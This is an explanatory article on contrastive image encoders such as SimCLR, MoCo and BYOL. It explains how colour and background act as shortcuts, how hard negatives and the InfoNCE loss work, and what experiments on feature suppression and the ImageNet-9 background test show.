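# Colour and background shortcuts in contrastive image representations, and the effect of hard negatives

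## How a contrastive image encoder is trained

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled pictures. The network, called an encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers, its embedding. Training adjusts the encoder until two altered copies of one picture get similar embeddings and copies of different pictures get dissimilar ones. People then use the embeddings for tasks such as recognising objects, but the embeddings can group pictures by colour. Jiang, Ishwar and Aeron (2021), in *Hard Negative Sampling via Regularized Optimal Transport for Contrastive Representation Learning*, trained an encoder using comparison pictures that were hard for it to distinguish from the original. In the resulting embeddings, one bird with yellow plumage was close to other yellow birds and far from birds of other colours.

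Contrastive training dates back to work by Hadsell and colleagues in 2006, but it only began to rival training on labelled pictures around 2020. Two systems from that time are still the standard examples. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, developed at Facebook. A few months later, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, developed at Google. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a classifier using the largest SimCLR encoder reached 76.5% accuracy. This matched a standard network trained with labels, though the SimCLR network was four times as wide.

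### One training step

SimCLR begins by making two random variants of a photograph. Each is a crop, enlarged back to full size and sometimes mirrored, with altered colours and some blur. If the photograph shows a yellow bird on a branch, one variant might show the bird's head in a greenish tint, and the other the whole bird and part of the branch in grey. Researchers call the variants views and the random changes augmentations. One view is the anchor (called the query in MoCo), and the training step compares all the others with it. The second view of the same photograph is the positive, and views of any other photograph are negatives.

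Each view then passes through the encoder, usually a convolutional network of the ResNet family. ResNet-50, a common choice, outputs 2,048 numbers. In SimCLR, a second, much smaller network called the projection head reduces these to a vector of 128 numbers. SimCLR then divides this vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1. The vectors therefore all lie on the surface of a sphere and differ only in direction.

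The similarity of two views is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For vectors u and v of length 1, this equals the dot product u·v. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The squared distance between them is 2 − 2u·v, so more similar vectors are also closer together.

A formula called the loss combines these similarities into a single number, which is low when the anchor is much closer to its positive than to its negatives. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight in the encoder and the head would alter the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this process with the next batch of photographs.

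After training, SimCLR's users discard the projection head and keep the encoder's output, a vector of 2,048 numbers. Chen and colleagues found that this vector gave more than 10 percentage points better accuracy on ImageNet than the head's output. They suspected that the head removes information about whatever the augmentations change, and tested this by training small networks to predict, from either vector, how a picture had been altered. The networks identified rotation correctly 67.6% of the time from the encoder's output and 25.6% from the head's, where chance is 25%. Whether a picture was in colour or in grey remained easy to predict from both (99.3% and 97.4%, against 80% for guessing). Which pictures count as similar therefore depends on which of the two vectors the researcher compares.

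### The InfoNCE loss

SimCLR and MoCo use versions of the same loss, InfoNCE. Write x for the anchor, x⁺ for its positive, x₁⁻ to xₘ⁻ for its m negatives, and f(x) for the unit-length vector of x. The anchor's similarity to its positive is then s⁺ = f(x)·f(x⁺), and its similarity to the i-th negative is sᵢ = f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻). The loss for one anchor is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp(s_i/\tau)}$$

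where τ, the temperature, is a constant that the researcher sets. He and colleagues read the formula as a multiple-choice question. There are m + 1 candidates, the fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right one, and the loss is low when that probability is near 1.

Two-dimensional vectors are enough to see it work. Put the anchor at (1, 0) and set τ to 0.5.

| View | Vector | Similarity to anchor | Exponential of similarity/τ | Share of the total |
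|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.53 |
| Negative A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.36 |
| Negative B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The positive's share is 0.53, so the loss is −log 0.53, or 0.63. If all three candidates were equally similar to the anchor, the share would be one third and the loss would be 1.10, the same as for random guessing.

Moving the positive onto the anchor lowers the loss from 0.63 to 0.46. Moving negative A away instead, so that its similarity to the anchor falls from 0.6 to 0, lowers the loss to 0.34. The same reduction for negative B, from 0 to −0.6, lowers it only to 0.55, because B contributed little to the total. The negatives nearest the anchor therefore have the most influence on the update. The size of the difference depends on the temperature. At τ = 0.5, negative A has 3.3 times the weight of B, and at 0.07, the value in MoCo,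 it has about 5,300 times the weight.

The formula has no term for what the photographs show, so the arithmetic is the same whether negative A is a yellow taxi or another yellow bird.

### Where the negatives come from

SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch. A batch of N photographs gives 2N views. Each view serves once as the anchor, with one other view as its positive and the remaining 2(N − 1) as negatives, and the program averages the loss over all the anchors. More negatives therefore require a bigger batch. Chen and colleagues used batches of up to 8,192 photographs, which gives 16,382 negatives per anchor, and ran their experiments on 32 to 128 specialised processor cores, depending on the batch size.

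MoCo gets around the limit by keeping a queue of old embeddings (65,536 in the main experiments). It compares each anchor with the whole queue, then adds the embeddings from the current batch and drops the oldest. With batches of 256 photographs, an embedding stays in the queue for 256 steps. The encoder changes during training, so embeddings from different steps would soon stop being comparable. MoCo therefore uses two encoders. The loss trains only the one that encodes anchors. The other encodes positives, whose embeddings fill the queue, and its weights change slowly: at each step they become 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the trained encoder's. In a test with a smaller queue, He and colleagues got 59.0% accuracy on ImageNet at this setting and 55.2% when the second encoder kept 90% of its old weights at each step, and training failed when the second encoder copied the first.

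SimCLR and MoCo both select negatives without regard to what they show. The photographs in a SimCLR batch are a random sample of the collection, and *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) notes that MoCo's queue amounts to one too. Some negatives will therefore show the same kind of thing as the anchor, which Chuang, Robinson and colleagues call sampling bias in *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020). If all classes are equally common, the chance that a given negative shares the anchor's class is one divided by the number of classes. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten equal classes, that chance is one in ten, so a batch of 512 pictures gives each anchor 1,022 negatives, of which about 102 show its own class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, MoCo's queue would hold around 65 negatives from the anchor's class.

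These are same-class negatives. Much of the literature calls them false negatives, because the training step treats them as different from the anchor even though they count as the same for object recognition. They are easy to leave out when the images are labelled, but without labels nobody knows which they are. A researcher who had labels for the whole collection would have less reason to train this way.

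A hard negative is a negative that the current encoder places close to the anchor, as with negative A above. *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (Cai, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) measures hardness by the dot product of the two unit-length vectors. Hardness therefore depends on both the anchor and the current encoder. The same taxi can be a hard negative for a yellow bird and an easy one for a crow, and it may stop being hard for the yellow bird as training goes on.

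The two definitions overlap. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, would ideally draw negatives that lie close to the anchor but belong to another class, since those are the encoder's real mistakes. But they expect the closest pictures to be the most likely to share the anchor's class, and Cai and colleagues found this on ImageNet, where same-class negatives were over-represented among the hardest 5%. Any method that selects hard negatives will therefore also select same-class ones. Desai, Ghose and Chakraborty (2025), in *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning*, describe the opposite risk, that a filter meant to remove same-class negatives can discard difficult pictures that belong to other classes.

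### Testing what an embedding holds

The loss measures how well an encoder matches views, but encoders are rarely wanted for that task. To test whether the embeddings are useful for other tasks, researchers mostly use a linear readout (also called linear evaluation). They freeze the encoder, compute embeddings for a set of labelled pictures and train a linear classifier on them. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Because this classifier is so simple, high accuracy on new pictures means that the embedding already contains the information needed to identify the classes in an accessible form.

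The labels can also describe properties other than object class. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, trained encoders on artificial images that each had one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures, and fitted a separate readout for each property. Separate readouts can show an encoder gaining one kind of information while losing another. They use the term "feature suppression" to mean that an encoder discards a useful feature when other features are enough for the training task.

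A linear classifier can recognise birds accurately from an encoder's embeddings even when those embeddings group birds mainly by colour. Suppose that colour produces large differences in many of an embedding's numbers and shape produces a small difference in just one. The classifier can put a heavy weight on that one number and separate birds from cars by shape. Cosine similarity has no such weights, so the pictures nearest to a yellow bird will mostly be yellow.

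### Shortcuts depend on the task

The term "shortcut" comes from research on networks trained with labels. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons on pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It did no better than guessing on pictures where position was unrelated to shape, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the right answer, and Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder".

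A contrastive encoder is trained on one task, matching views, and then used for another. A shortcut is a feature that solves the first task but fails on the second, so whether colour is a shortcut depends on the second task. If that task is telling birds from cars, colour is a shortcut, because both come in yellow and many other colours. A class feature is a property that helps to define the class, such as the outline of a wing or a wheel in this example.

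For telling some flowers apart, colour is good evidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, trained encoders with colour changes of increasing strength. The stronger the changes, the less colour information the embeddings held, and the worse a linear readout did at classifying flowers and food. Lee and colleagues then added a second training task, in which the network had to work out how the cropping and the colour changes of two views differed. Accuracy on flowers rose from 59.2% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include birds and cars, it barely moved, from 82.4% to 82.8%. The second task also preserved information about position, so colour may not deserve all the credit for the gain on flowers, but the first experiment varied colour alone and points the same way. (The encoders in both comparisons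 were of a type called SimSiam, which trains on positives only. The results bear on the value of colour and say nothing about negatives.)

Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Planckian Jitter*: colour is irrelevant to recognising vehicles but critical for natural classes such as birds and vegetables. For birds, the importance of colour also depends on the task, since plumage colour helps much more in separating a goldfinch from a bullfinch than in separating birds from cars. Colour can matter for cars too. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) give the example of telling red cars from yellow ones, a task on which an encoder that ignores colour does poorly.

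Whether a background is a shortcut also depends on the task. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach. These networks use grass as a shortcut for finding cows, though grass would be the right feature for sorting photographs by landscape.

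## Why colour and background identify an image's second view

An encoder can lower the loss by using any property that two views of one photograph share and that most other photographs lack. Colour often meets both conditions. In a photograph of a yellow bird among green leaves, one random crop may contain the bird's head and another its tail, but both will probably be mostly green with some yellow. A crop from a photograph of a harbour will probably be blue and grey.

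### Matching views by colour

A colour histogram sorts a picture's pixels into bins by colour and gives the share of pixels in each bin, ignoring their positions. The overlap of two histograms is the sum, over all bins, of the smaller of the two shares. The table below uses four bins and invented shares.

| View | Green | Yellow | Blue | Grey | Overlap with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor: yellow bird in leaves | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
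| Positive: another crop of the same photograph | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Negative: harbour | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Negative: another yellow bird, against the sky | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

An encoder that recorded only these four shares would easily pick out the positive. Its loss would be low even though it would put the two birds far apart.

Real batches are much larger, but colour can still be enough. In SimCLR's largest batches, each anchor has 16,383 candidates, and picking one takes about 14 yes-or-no distinctions, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A colour histogram with a few dozen bins can hold far more information than that, although some photographs will have nearly the same colours.

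Chen and colleagues plotted histograms of pixel intensity for several crops of two photographs. Crops of the same photograph had similar histograms, and crops of different photographs had different ones. The researchers concluded that histograms alone are enough to tell images apart, and conjectured that networks exploit this. The plots cover only two photographs, and they show that the cue is available, not that an encoder uses it. Removing the cue and measuring how the embeddings change gives better evidence.

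Chen and colleagues compared augmentations singly and in pairs. They cropped each photograph to a standard size, then applied the augmentations under test to one copy and left the other unchanged. They trained an encoder on these pairs of copies and measured its ImageNet accuracy with a linear readout. All the scores are lower than SimCLR's usual ones because one copy was left unchanged.

| Changes to one of the two copies | ImageNet accuracy |
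|---|---|
| Colour distortion only | 18.8% |
| Further cropping only | 33.1% |
| Cropping, then rotation | 30.2% |
| Cropping, then blanking out a patch | 33.9% |
| Cropping, then blur | 35.0% |
| Cropping, then random noise | 39.9% |
| Cropping, then an edge filter | 46.0% |
| Cropping, then colour distortion | 56.3% |

With a single augmentation, the network identified the positive almost perfectly, but its embeddings were still poor. Adding colour distortion to cropping made the matching task harder and raised accuracy by 23 points. Rotation also alters the view but lowered accuracy slightly, so difficulty alone does not explain the gain. The second-best partner for cropping was the edge filter, which keeps outlines and discards most of the colour. This is consistent with the idea that the network had been using colour instead of shape to match views.

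The same pattern appears when both views are fully augmented. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced the BYOL method, includes a reproduction of SimCLR that reached 67.9%. Removing colour distortion lowered this by 22.2 points, and using only cropping lowered it to 40.3%.

When Chen and colleagues raised the strength of colour distortion from one eighth to its full value, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while that of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. The network trained with labels has to put a yellow bird and a yellow taxi in different classes, so it cannot classify well by colour alone, and distorting the colours mostly destroys information it could use.

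BYOL depends less on colour distortion. It uses no negatives, and trains an encoder to predict, from one view, the output that a slowly changing copy of the encoder gives for the other view. Its accuracy was 72.5% with all augmentations, 63.4% without colour distortion and 59.4% with cropping alone. *Bootstrap your own latent* argues that this is because a contrastive encoder need not learn other features once colour separates the positive from the negatives, whereas BYOL's encoder benefits from keeping any other information in the copy's output. The comparison makes it plausible that training against negatives encourages the colour shortcut. It does not isolate the effect of negatives, because BYOL also has an extra prediction network, and its own accuracy also fell without colour distortion.

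### What colour distortion removes and leaves

SimCLR's colour distortion changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each view by random amounts, and turns one view in five grey. The yellow bird may be orange in one view and grey in the other. The two views then have different colour histograms, so the encoder has to use something else to match the views.

The distortion applies the same change across the whole view, so edges, textures and the arrangement of light and dark areas mostly survive. The leaves may turn bluish, but they keep their outlines and still surround the bird. Some colour information also survives, because the amounts of distortion are random and two views will sometimes get similar changes.

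Converting every image to greyscale would remove hue completely, but *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that researchers usually don't do this because many later tasks need colour. Randomly distorting colours is a compromise that makes colour unreliable for matching views but still lets the encoder take colour images.

### The cost of making colour unreliable

The compromise still loses some colour information. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes how training discards fine differences in petal colour by pulling together two differently coloured views of the same flower. The flower experiments by Lee and colleagues, discussed above, measured such a loss directly.

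Xiao, Wang and colleagues tried to keep colour in the representation without letting the network solve the whole task with it. They gave the network several projection heads, each with its own embedding space. One space is trained to be invariant to every augmentation, as in ordinary training. In the colour space, the positive gets the same colour change as the anchor, and the negatives include views of the same photograph with other colour changes, so the network must retain colour to tell them apart. A rotation space works in the same way.

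Encoders trained on 100 ImageNet classes were tested on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species. Ordinary MoCo reached 36.2% accuracy, while the new method reached 40.0% with a rotation space and 44.0% when a space that keeps colour information was added. The colour space therefore accounted for about half of the gain. On a set of 200 bird species, adding it raised accuracy only from 38.8% to 39.6%, and on the coarser task of classifying the original 100 classes, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 79.2%.

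Zini and colleagues replaced the colour distortion with Planckian jitter, which imitates changes in lighting. It picks a colour temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, roughly from warm lamplight to blue skylight, and recolours the picture as if that light had fallen on it. A yellow bird gets a warmer or cooler tint but never becomes purple. The method then varies brightness and contrast.

In one test, classifiers trained on embeddings of birds, fruit and vegetables in white light were tested on relit pictures. Accuracy stayed nearly level from 4,000 to 14,000 kelvin with Planckian jitter, but dropped with the usual distortion as the light moved away from white. The usual, stronger distortion therefore made the encoder lose information about the colours of objects without giving it the best protection against realistic lighting.

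Milder distortion brings back the original problem, however. Zini and colleagues expected shape and texture to suffer, because colour could again solve some of the matching. They therefore trained one encoder with each kind of distortion and joined their outputs into a single embedding, which raised accuracy by more than 5% on several tasks. (Most of these encoders were of the SimSiam type, so colour distortion carries this cost even without negatives.)

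Low accuracy on bird photographs is weaker evidence than it may seem that losing colour information harms an encoder. *Bootstrap your own latent* reports that a readout on its reproduced SimCLR scored 42.4% on Birdsnap, a set of bird species, against 53.7% for an encoder trained with labels. But SimCLR was even further behind on car models (49.3% against 66.7%), where colour helps little. BYOL, which used the same augmentations, scored 57.2% on the birds. SimCLR's low score therefore probably reflects a wider difficulty with fine distinctions, and colour may be part of it.

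### Why backgrounds escape the usual augmentations

Two crops of a photograph often also share their background. Grass, water and sky tend to extend well beyond the object, so both crops usually contain some. A small object can fall outside one crop, in which case the two views share only the background.

Wang, Machiraju and colleagues (2022) argue in *CLAD* that two parts of ordinary contrastive training encourage a model to use the background. Pulling the positive closer to the anchor rewards features of the background they share. Pushing negatives away also rewards sensitivity to background, since most negatives have a different one. For the yellow bird, encoding the leaves helps the model place the second crop nearby and the harbour far away.

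Colour distortion can apply the same rule to every pixel, whatever the picture shows, but replacing a background requires identifying which pixels belong to the object. The standard augmentations don't have this information. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (Ryali, Schwab and Morcos, 2021) describes them as treating images "holistically". Cropping changes how much background is visible, blur softens both object and background, and blanking out a random patch may remove either. To swap backgrounds during training, Ryali and colleagues first had to build a separate network that finds the main object without human labels.

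In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which differences between pictures the standard augmentations obscure. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows landbirds and waterbirds, each against land or water, which gives four groups of pictures. For each pair of groups, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and tested it on augmented pictures. They used its error rate to estimate how often augmentation makes a picture from one group look like one from the other.

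The error was 25.3% for groups with the same background but different kinds of bird, 11.2% for groups with the same kind of bird but different backgrounds, and 7.8% when both differed. The order was the same in three other datasets, although in one the first two figures were close (16.3% and 13.6%). Hamidieh and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to argue that such augmentations make the embeddings easier to separate by background than by kind of bird, even when all four groups are equally common.

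These error rates may differ because augmentation blurs the bird more than the background, but also because a landbird is harder to tell from a waterbird than a forest is from a lake, even before augmentation. In either case, background remains a dependable cue after the standard augmentations. Finding out whether trained encoders rely on it requires testing the encoders themselves.

### The ImageNet-9 test

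The usual test is ImageNet-9, which *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced to separate the influence of objects from that of backgrounds. It groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The test set has 450 pictures per class, or 4,050 in all. The researchers used a segmentation program to cut out the objects, then pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures.

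The two most important versions are Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. In Mixed-Same, each object has a background from another picture of its own class, so a bird might move from one tree to another. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a randomly chosen class, so the bird might replace a fish or a car. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

Comparing Mixed-Rand with the unaltered photographs would exaggerate the effect of background, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and other flaws that can also cause mistakes. Mixed-Same pictures have the same kinds of flaws, so comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same largely cancels out their effect. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses ImageNet-9 and matches the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand pictures one to one, so that each pair has the same object at the same size and position.

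Backgrounds carry information about class. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on pictures with the objects removed, and the networks reached about 40 to 50% accuracy on ordinary pictures, compared with 11% for guessing. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by using backgrounds, as long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures.

Ryali and colleagues ran the test on four ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet, three without labels and one with labels. MoCo-v2, a later version of MoCo, was the only one of the four trained with negatives. SwAV groups views into clusters and trains the encoder to predict one view's cluster from another view.

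| Test pictures | Trained with labels | MoCo-v2 | BYOL | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.6% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Mixed-Same | 86.2% | 81.8% | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| Mixed-Rand | 78.9% | 70.7% | 79.6% | 71.3% |
| Background always from the next class in a fixed order | 77.2% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 69.0% |
| Object on black | 86.8% | 74.4% | 83.5% | 79.4% |
| Background only | 16.3% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 15.8% |
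| Background gap, in points | 7.3 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 10.9 |

MoCo-v2 lost 11.1 points of accuracy when the background no longer matched the object's class, while the network trained with labels lost 7.3. MoCo-v2 still classified 70.7% of these mismatched (Mixed-Rand) pictures correctly, so its embeddings held a good deal of information about the objects. With the object removed, it did only slightly better than chance. The background seems to have affected its predictions when an object was present, but not to have been enough on its own to identify the class.

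The gap has to be read alongside the two accuracies it compares. As Wang and colleagues note, a model can have a small gap because it does badly on both sets of pictures, and a model that always guessed would have a gap of about zero. BYOL's gap of 6.6 is more impressive because its accuracy on Mixed-Same matched that of the network trained with labels.

Since the object is the same in both versions, the gap is good evidence that the answers depend on background. It is less clear how much of this dependence comes from the encoder and how much from the linear classifier. The classifier learned from ordinary photographs, in which birds often appear among leaves and fish in water, so it may put weight on background even when the embedding also contains the animal's shape. Hamidieh and colleagues reduced this problem in their experiments by training the linear classifier on balanced pictures,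 in which background gave no clue to class.

A large gap does not show that negatives caused it either, because SwAV has no negatives and its gap was almost as large as MoCo-v2's. Training data also matter. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 14 points for networks trained with labels on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes alone. They tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of pictures explained the difference, and found no evidence for either.

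The comparison also changes with longer training. BYOL's gap rose from 6.6 to 9.1 points and SwAV's from 10.9 to 11.4, while MoCo-v2's fell from 11.1 to 10.0. Ryali and colleagues suggest that MoCo-v2's long queue of negatives may include some with backgrounds like the anchor's, which would discourage the encoder from relying on background. But MoCo-v2's change of about one point on 4,050 pictures could easily be chance, and the three methods differ in many ways besides their negatives. Isolating the effect of negatives requires encoders that differ only in the negatives used to train them.

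## Why the loss can be low when class features are ignored

Colour and background help an encoder match views, and the loss can reach its minimum without shape. An encoder that recorded both a bird's yellow plumage and the outline of its wing should be able to tell the bird from more negatives than one that recorded only the plumage, but encoders often drop harder features when researchers add an easy one to the images.

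### A definition of suppression

In their paper on shortcut solutions, Robinson and colleagues describe each picture by a list of feature values, such as its colour, shape and texture. A fixed process turns each list into a picture, and different lists always give different pictures. The encoder then maps the picture to a point on the unit sphere.

An encoder suppresses shape if its embeddings spread over the sphere in exactly the same way for every shape. Pictures of birds and cars would then land in the same places equally often, so no classifier could tell them apart from the embeddings. An encoder distinguishes shape if the embeddings of different shapes never overlap. Most real encoders fall between these extremes, so experiments report the accuracy of a readout rather than a yes or no.

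### Alignment and uniformity

The InfoNCE loss is easier to analyse when the number of negatives, m, is very large. For one anchor, the loss equals

$$\ell = -\frac{s^+}{\tau} + \log\left(e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s_i/\tau}\right)$$

As m grows, the sum over the negatives dwarfs the positive's term and approaches m times the average of exp(s/τ). The loss therefore grows like log m, whatever the encoder. Subtracting log m and averaging over all anchors leaves

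$$L = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\right]$$

where 𝔼 stands for an average. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved this limit and named the two properties it measures. The left-hand term measures alignment, and is lowest when both views of every picture get the same vector. The right-hand term measures uniformity, and is lowest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly.

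Because the uniformity term uses the exponential of the similarities, an even spread scores better than putting half the pictures at one pole and half at the other. If the term averaged the similarities themselves, the two arrangements would score the same. The table gives the limiting loss for two-dimensional vectors with perfect alignment and τ = 0.5. Values can be negative because log m is subtracted.

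| Where the encoder puts the pictures | Limiting loss |
|---|---|
| All at one point | 0 |
| Half at each of two opposite points | −0.67 |
| Evenly around the circle | −1.18 |

The uniformity term depends only on the overall spread of the vectors, so it would stay the same if the vectors for a bird and a car traded places on the circle. It does not require birds to be near other birds.

### Two encoders with the same minimum loss

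Robinson and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that, for any feature, there is an encoder that suppresses the feature and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible value of this limiting loss. They prove this by constructing the two encoders.

In a simple example, each picture shows one blob in one colour. The blob's hue is an angle on the colour wheel, and its shape is an angle on a second wheel that runs gradually from round to square to pointed and back to round. Every hue and every shape is equally likely, and the two are independent. The encoder maps each picture to a point on a circle.

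1. Define a colour encoder that takes any view and outputs the point at the hue angle of the original picture. Such a function exists because the proposition assumes that two different pictures never produce the same view, so each view has only one possible original.
2. Both views of a picture have the same original, so they get the same point. The alignment term is at its minimum.
3. Every hue is equally likely, so the outputs cover the circle evenly. The uniformity term is at its minimum.
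4. Since both terms are as low as they can be, no encoder has a lower total. For τ = 0.5, the total is −1.18.
5. Define a shape encoder in the same way, using the shape angle. Steps 2 to 4 apply unchanged, so its loss is also −1.18.
6. Because hue and shape are independent, square blobs come in the same mix of hues as round ones. The colour encoder spreads both over the circle in the same way, which means that it suppresses shape. The shape encoder gives each shape its own point, so it distinguishes shape.

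The general proof has any number of features and a sphere of any dimension, but the steps are the same.

The example also shows why recording shape as well as colour would not lower the loss. The colour encoder's outputs already fill the circle, so to separate two yellow blobs of different shapes, an encoder would have to move at least one of them closer to the orange or green blobs. An encoder can therefore suppress shape even at the exact minimum of the loss, so suppression does not necessarily mean that training stopped too early.

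### What the proof assumes

The encoder in the proof can be any function, however complicated. Such an encoder could still use colour after colour distortion, because it could work out the original picture from a distorted view and look up its hue. Real networks cannot do this, and in real data a yellow bird and an orange one may look the same once both are grey. Colour distortion can therefore stop an encoder from relying on colour in practice.

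The features in the proof vary continuously, with all values equally likely. Suppose instead that there are only ten colours. An encoder that records only colour maps all pictures to ten points, so one negative in ten lies at the same point as the anchor. With vectors of 128 numbers and τ = 0.5, the best arrangement of ten points gives a limiting loss about 0.36 above the minimum. The encoder could close most of this gap by using shape as well. So when the easy feature has few values, an encoder can lower the loss by learning other features too.

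Background and class are also not independent in most photographs. If birds appear among leaves more often than cars do, an encoder that records only green still captures some information about class. Wang and Isola also point out that no encoder can reach both minima exactly with a finite set of pictures, because perfect alignment leaves only one point per picture and a finite number of points cannot cover a sphere evenly.

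The proposition also allows both views to carry exactly the same features. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) instead considers an ideal case in which every feature of the second view differs at random from the anchor's. Small differences are more likely than large ones, but every combination of values is possible. To minimise the loss, an encoder must then match its similarities to how often each pair of feature values occurs together. Only an encoder that preserves all the distances between feature values can do this, so every minimiser recovers all the features, up to a rotation or reflection of the sphere.

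Ordinary augmentations do not meet this condition, because no crop or colour change turns a bird into a car. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that when some features stay fixed between views, an encoder that distorts the distances can have a lower loss than one that preserves them. The network's design then has more influence on what it learns, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this.

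### Planting an easy feature

Proposition 1 shows only that suppression is possible. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2021) tested whether it happens by adding a second feature to images and controlling how much that feature helped with matching.

In one experiment, ImageNet photographs were overlaid with handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Each photograph had one digit image copied to nine fixed places, and the number of different digit images ranged from one to 60,000. If there is only one, every negative carries it too, so it is useless for finding the positive, whereas with thousands the digit image nearly identifies the photograph. As the number rose, SimCLR's embeddings became better for classifying digits and much worse for classifying the photographs. A network trained on the same pictures with ImageNet labels kept almost the same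 accuracy throughout, so the digits had not made the objects too hard to see.

Another experiment used two digits on a blank 112 by 112 pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table shows how accurately a linear readout identified the small digit.

| Width of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Untrained network |
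|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 70 pixels | 99.1% | 74.5% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

The small digit never changed, but at the higher temperature, accuracy on it fell almost to that of an untrained network. Accuracy on the large digit stayed above 97% in every run. Random cropping sometimes cuts off a small digit, but it did so in every row and in the training with labels too, so cropping alone cannot explain the fall. The lower temperature delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

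The most extreme test added extra channels to each image's red, green and blue. Each extra channel held one bit of a random number, repeated at every pixel. The augmentations did not change these channels, so both views of an image had the same number. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of bits grew. Chen, Luo and Li report in an appendix that, on CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough for the encoder to ignore the picture completely. Larger batches, other contrastive losses and a MoCo-style queue all failed to prevent this.

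So few bits are enough partly because they already give most negatives a different number from the anchor. With k bits, a negative has the same number as the anchor with probability 1 in 2ᵏ. A batch of 1,024 images gives each anchor 2,046 negatives, so with 11 bits only about one of them matches. Learning features of the picture can then do little to lower the loss further. Each additional bit doubles the batch size needed to produce a match, and Chen, Luo and Li calculate that 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch.

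In preliminary runs, the random bits also harmed BYOL, which trains without negatives, so this kind of suppression does not require negatives. They did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input. It cannot reconstruct a picture from the random bits alone, so it has to keep information about the picture.

No photograph contains a signal as clean as these extra channels, and Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their datasets are not fully realistic. In a somewhat more natural test, *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) trained SimCLR on photographs of objects with a handwritten digit placed on top. A linear readout identified the object with 47.3% accuracy but the digit with only 14.9%, where guessing gives 10%. A network trained with both sets of labels reached 54.5% on objects and 93.0%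 on digits. MoCo and BYOL did about as badly as SimCLR on the digits.

Here the photograph suppressed the digit, the opposite of the result in the ImageNet experiment. A likely reason is that the ImageNet images had nine copies of a digit, so almost any crop contained at least part of one, while the single digit here could fall outside the crop. If so, how easy a feature is to learn depends on whether it survives in both views as well as on what it depicts.

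### Why training favours some features

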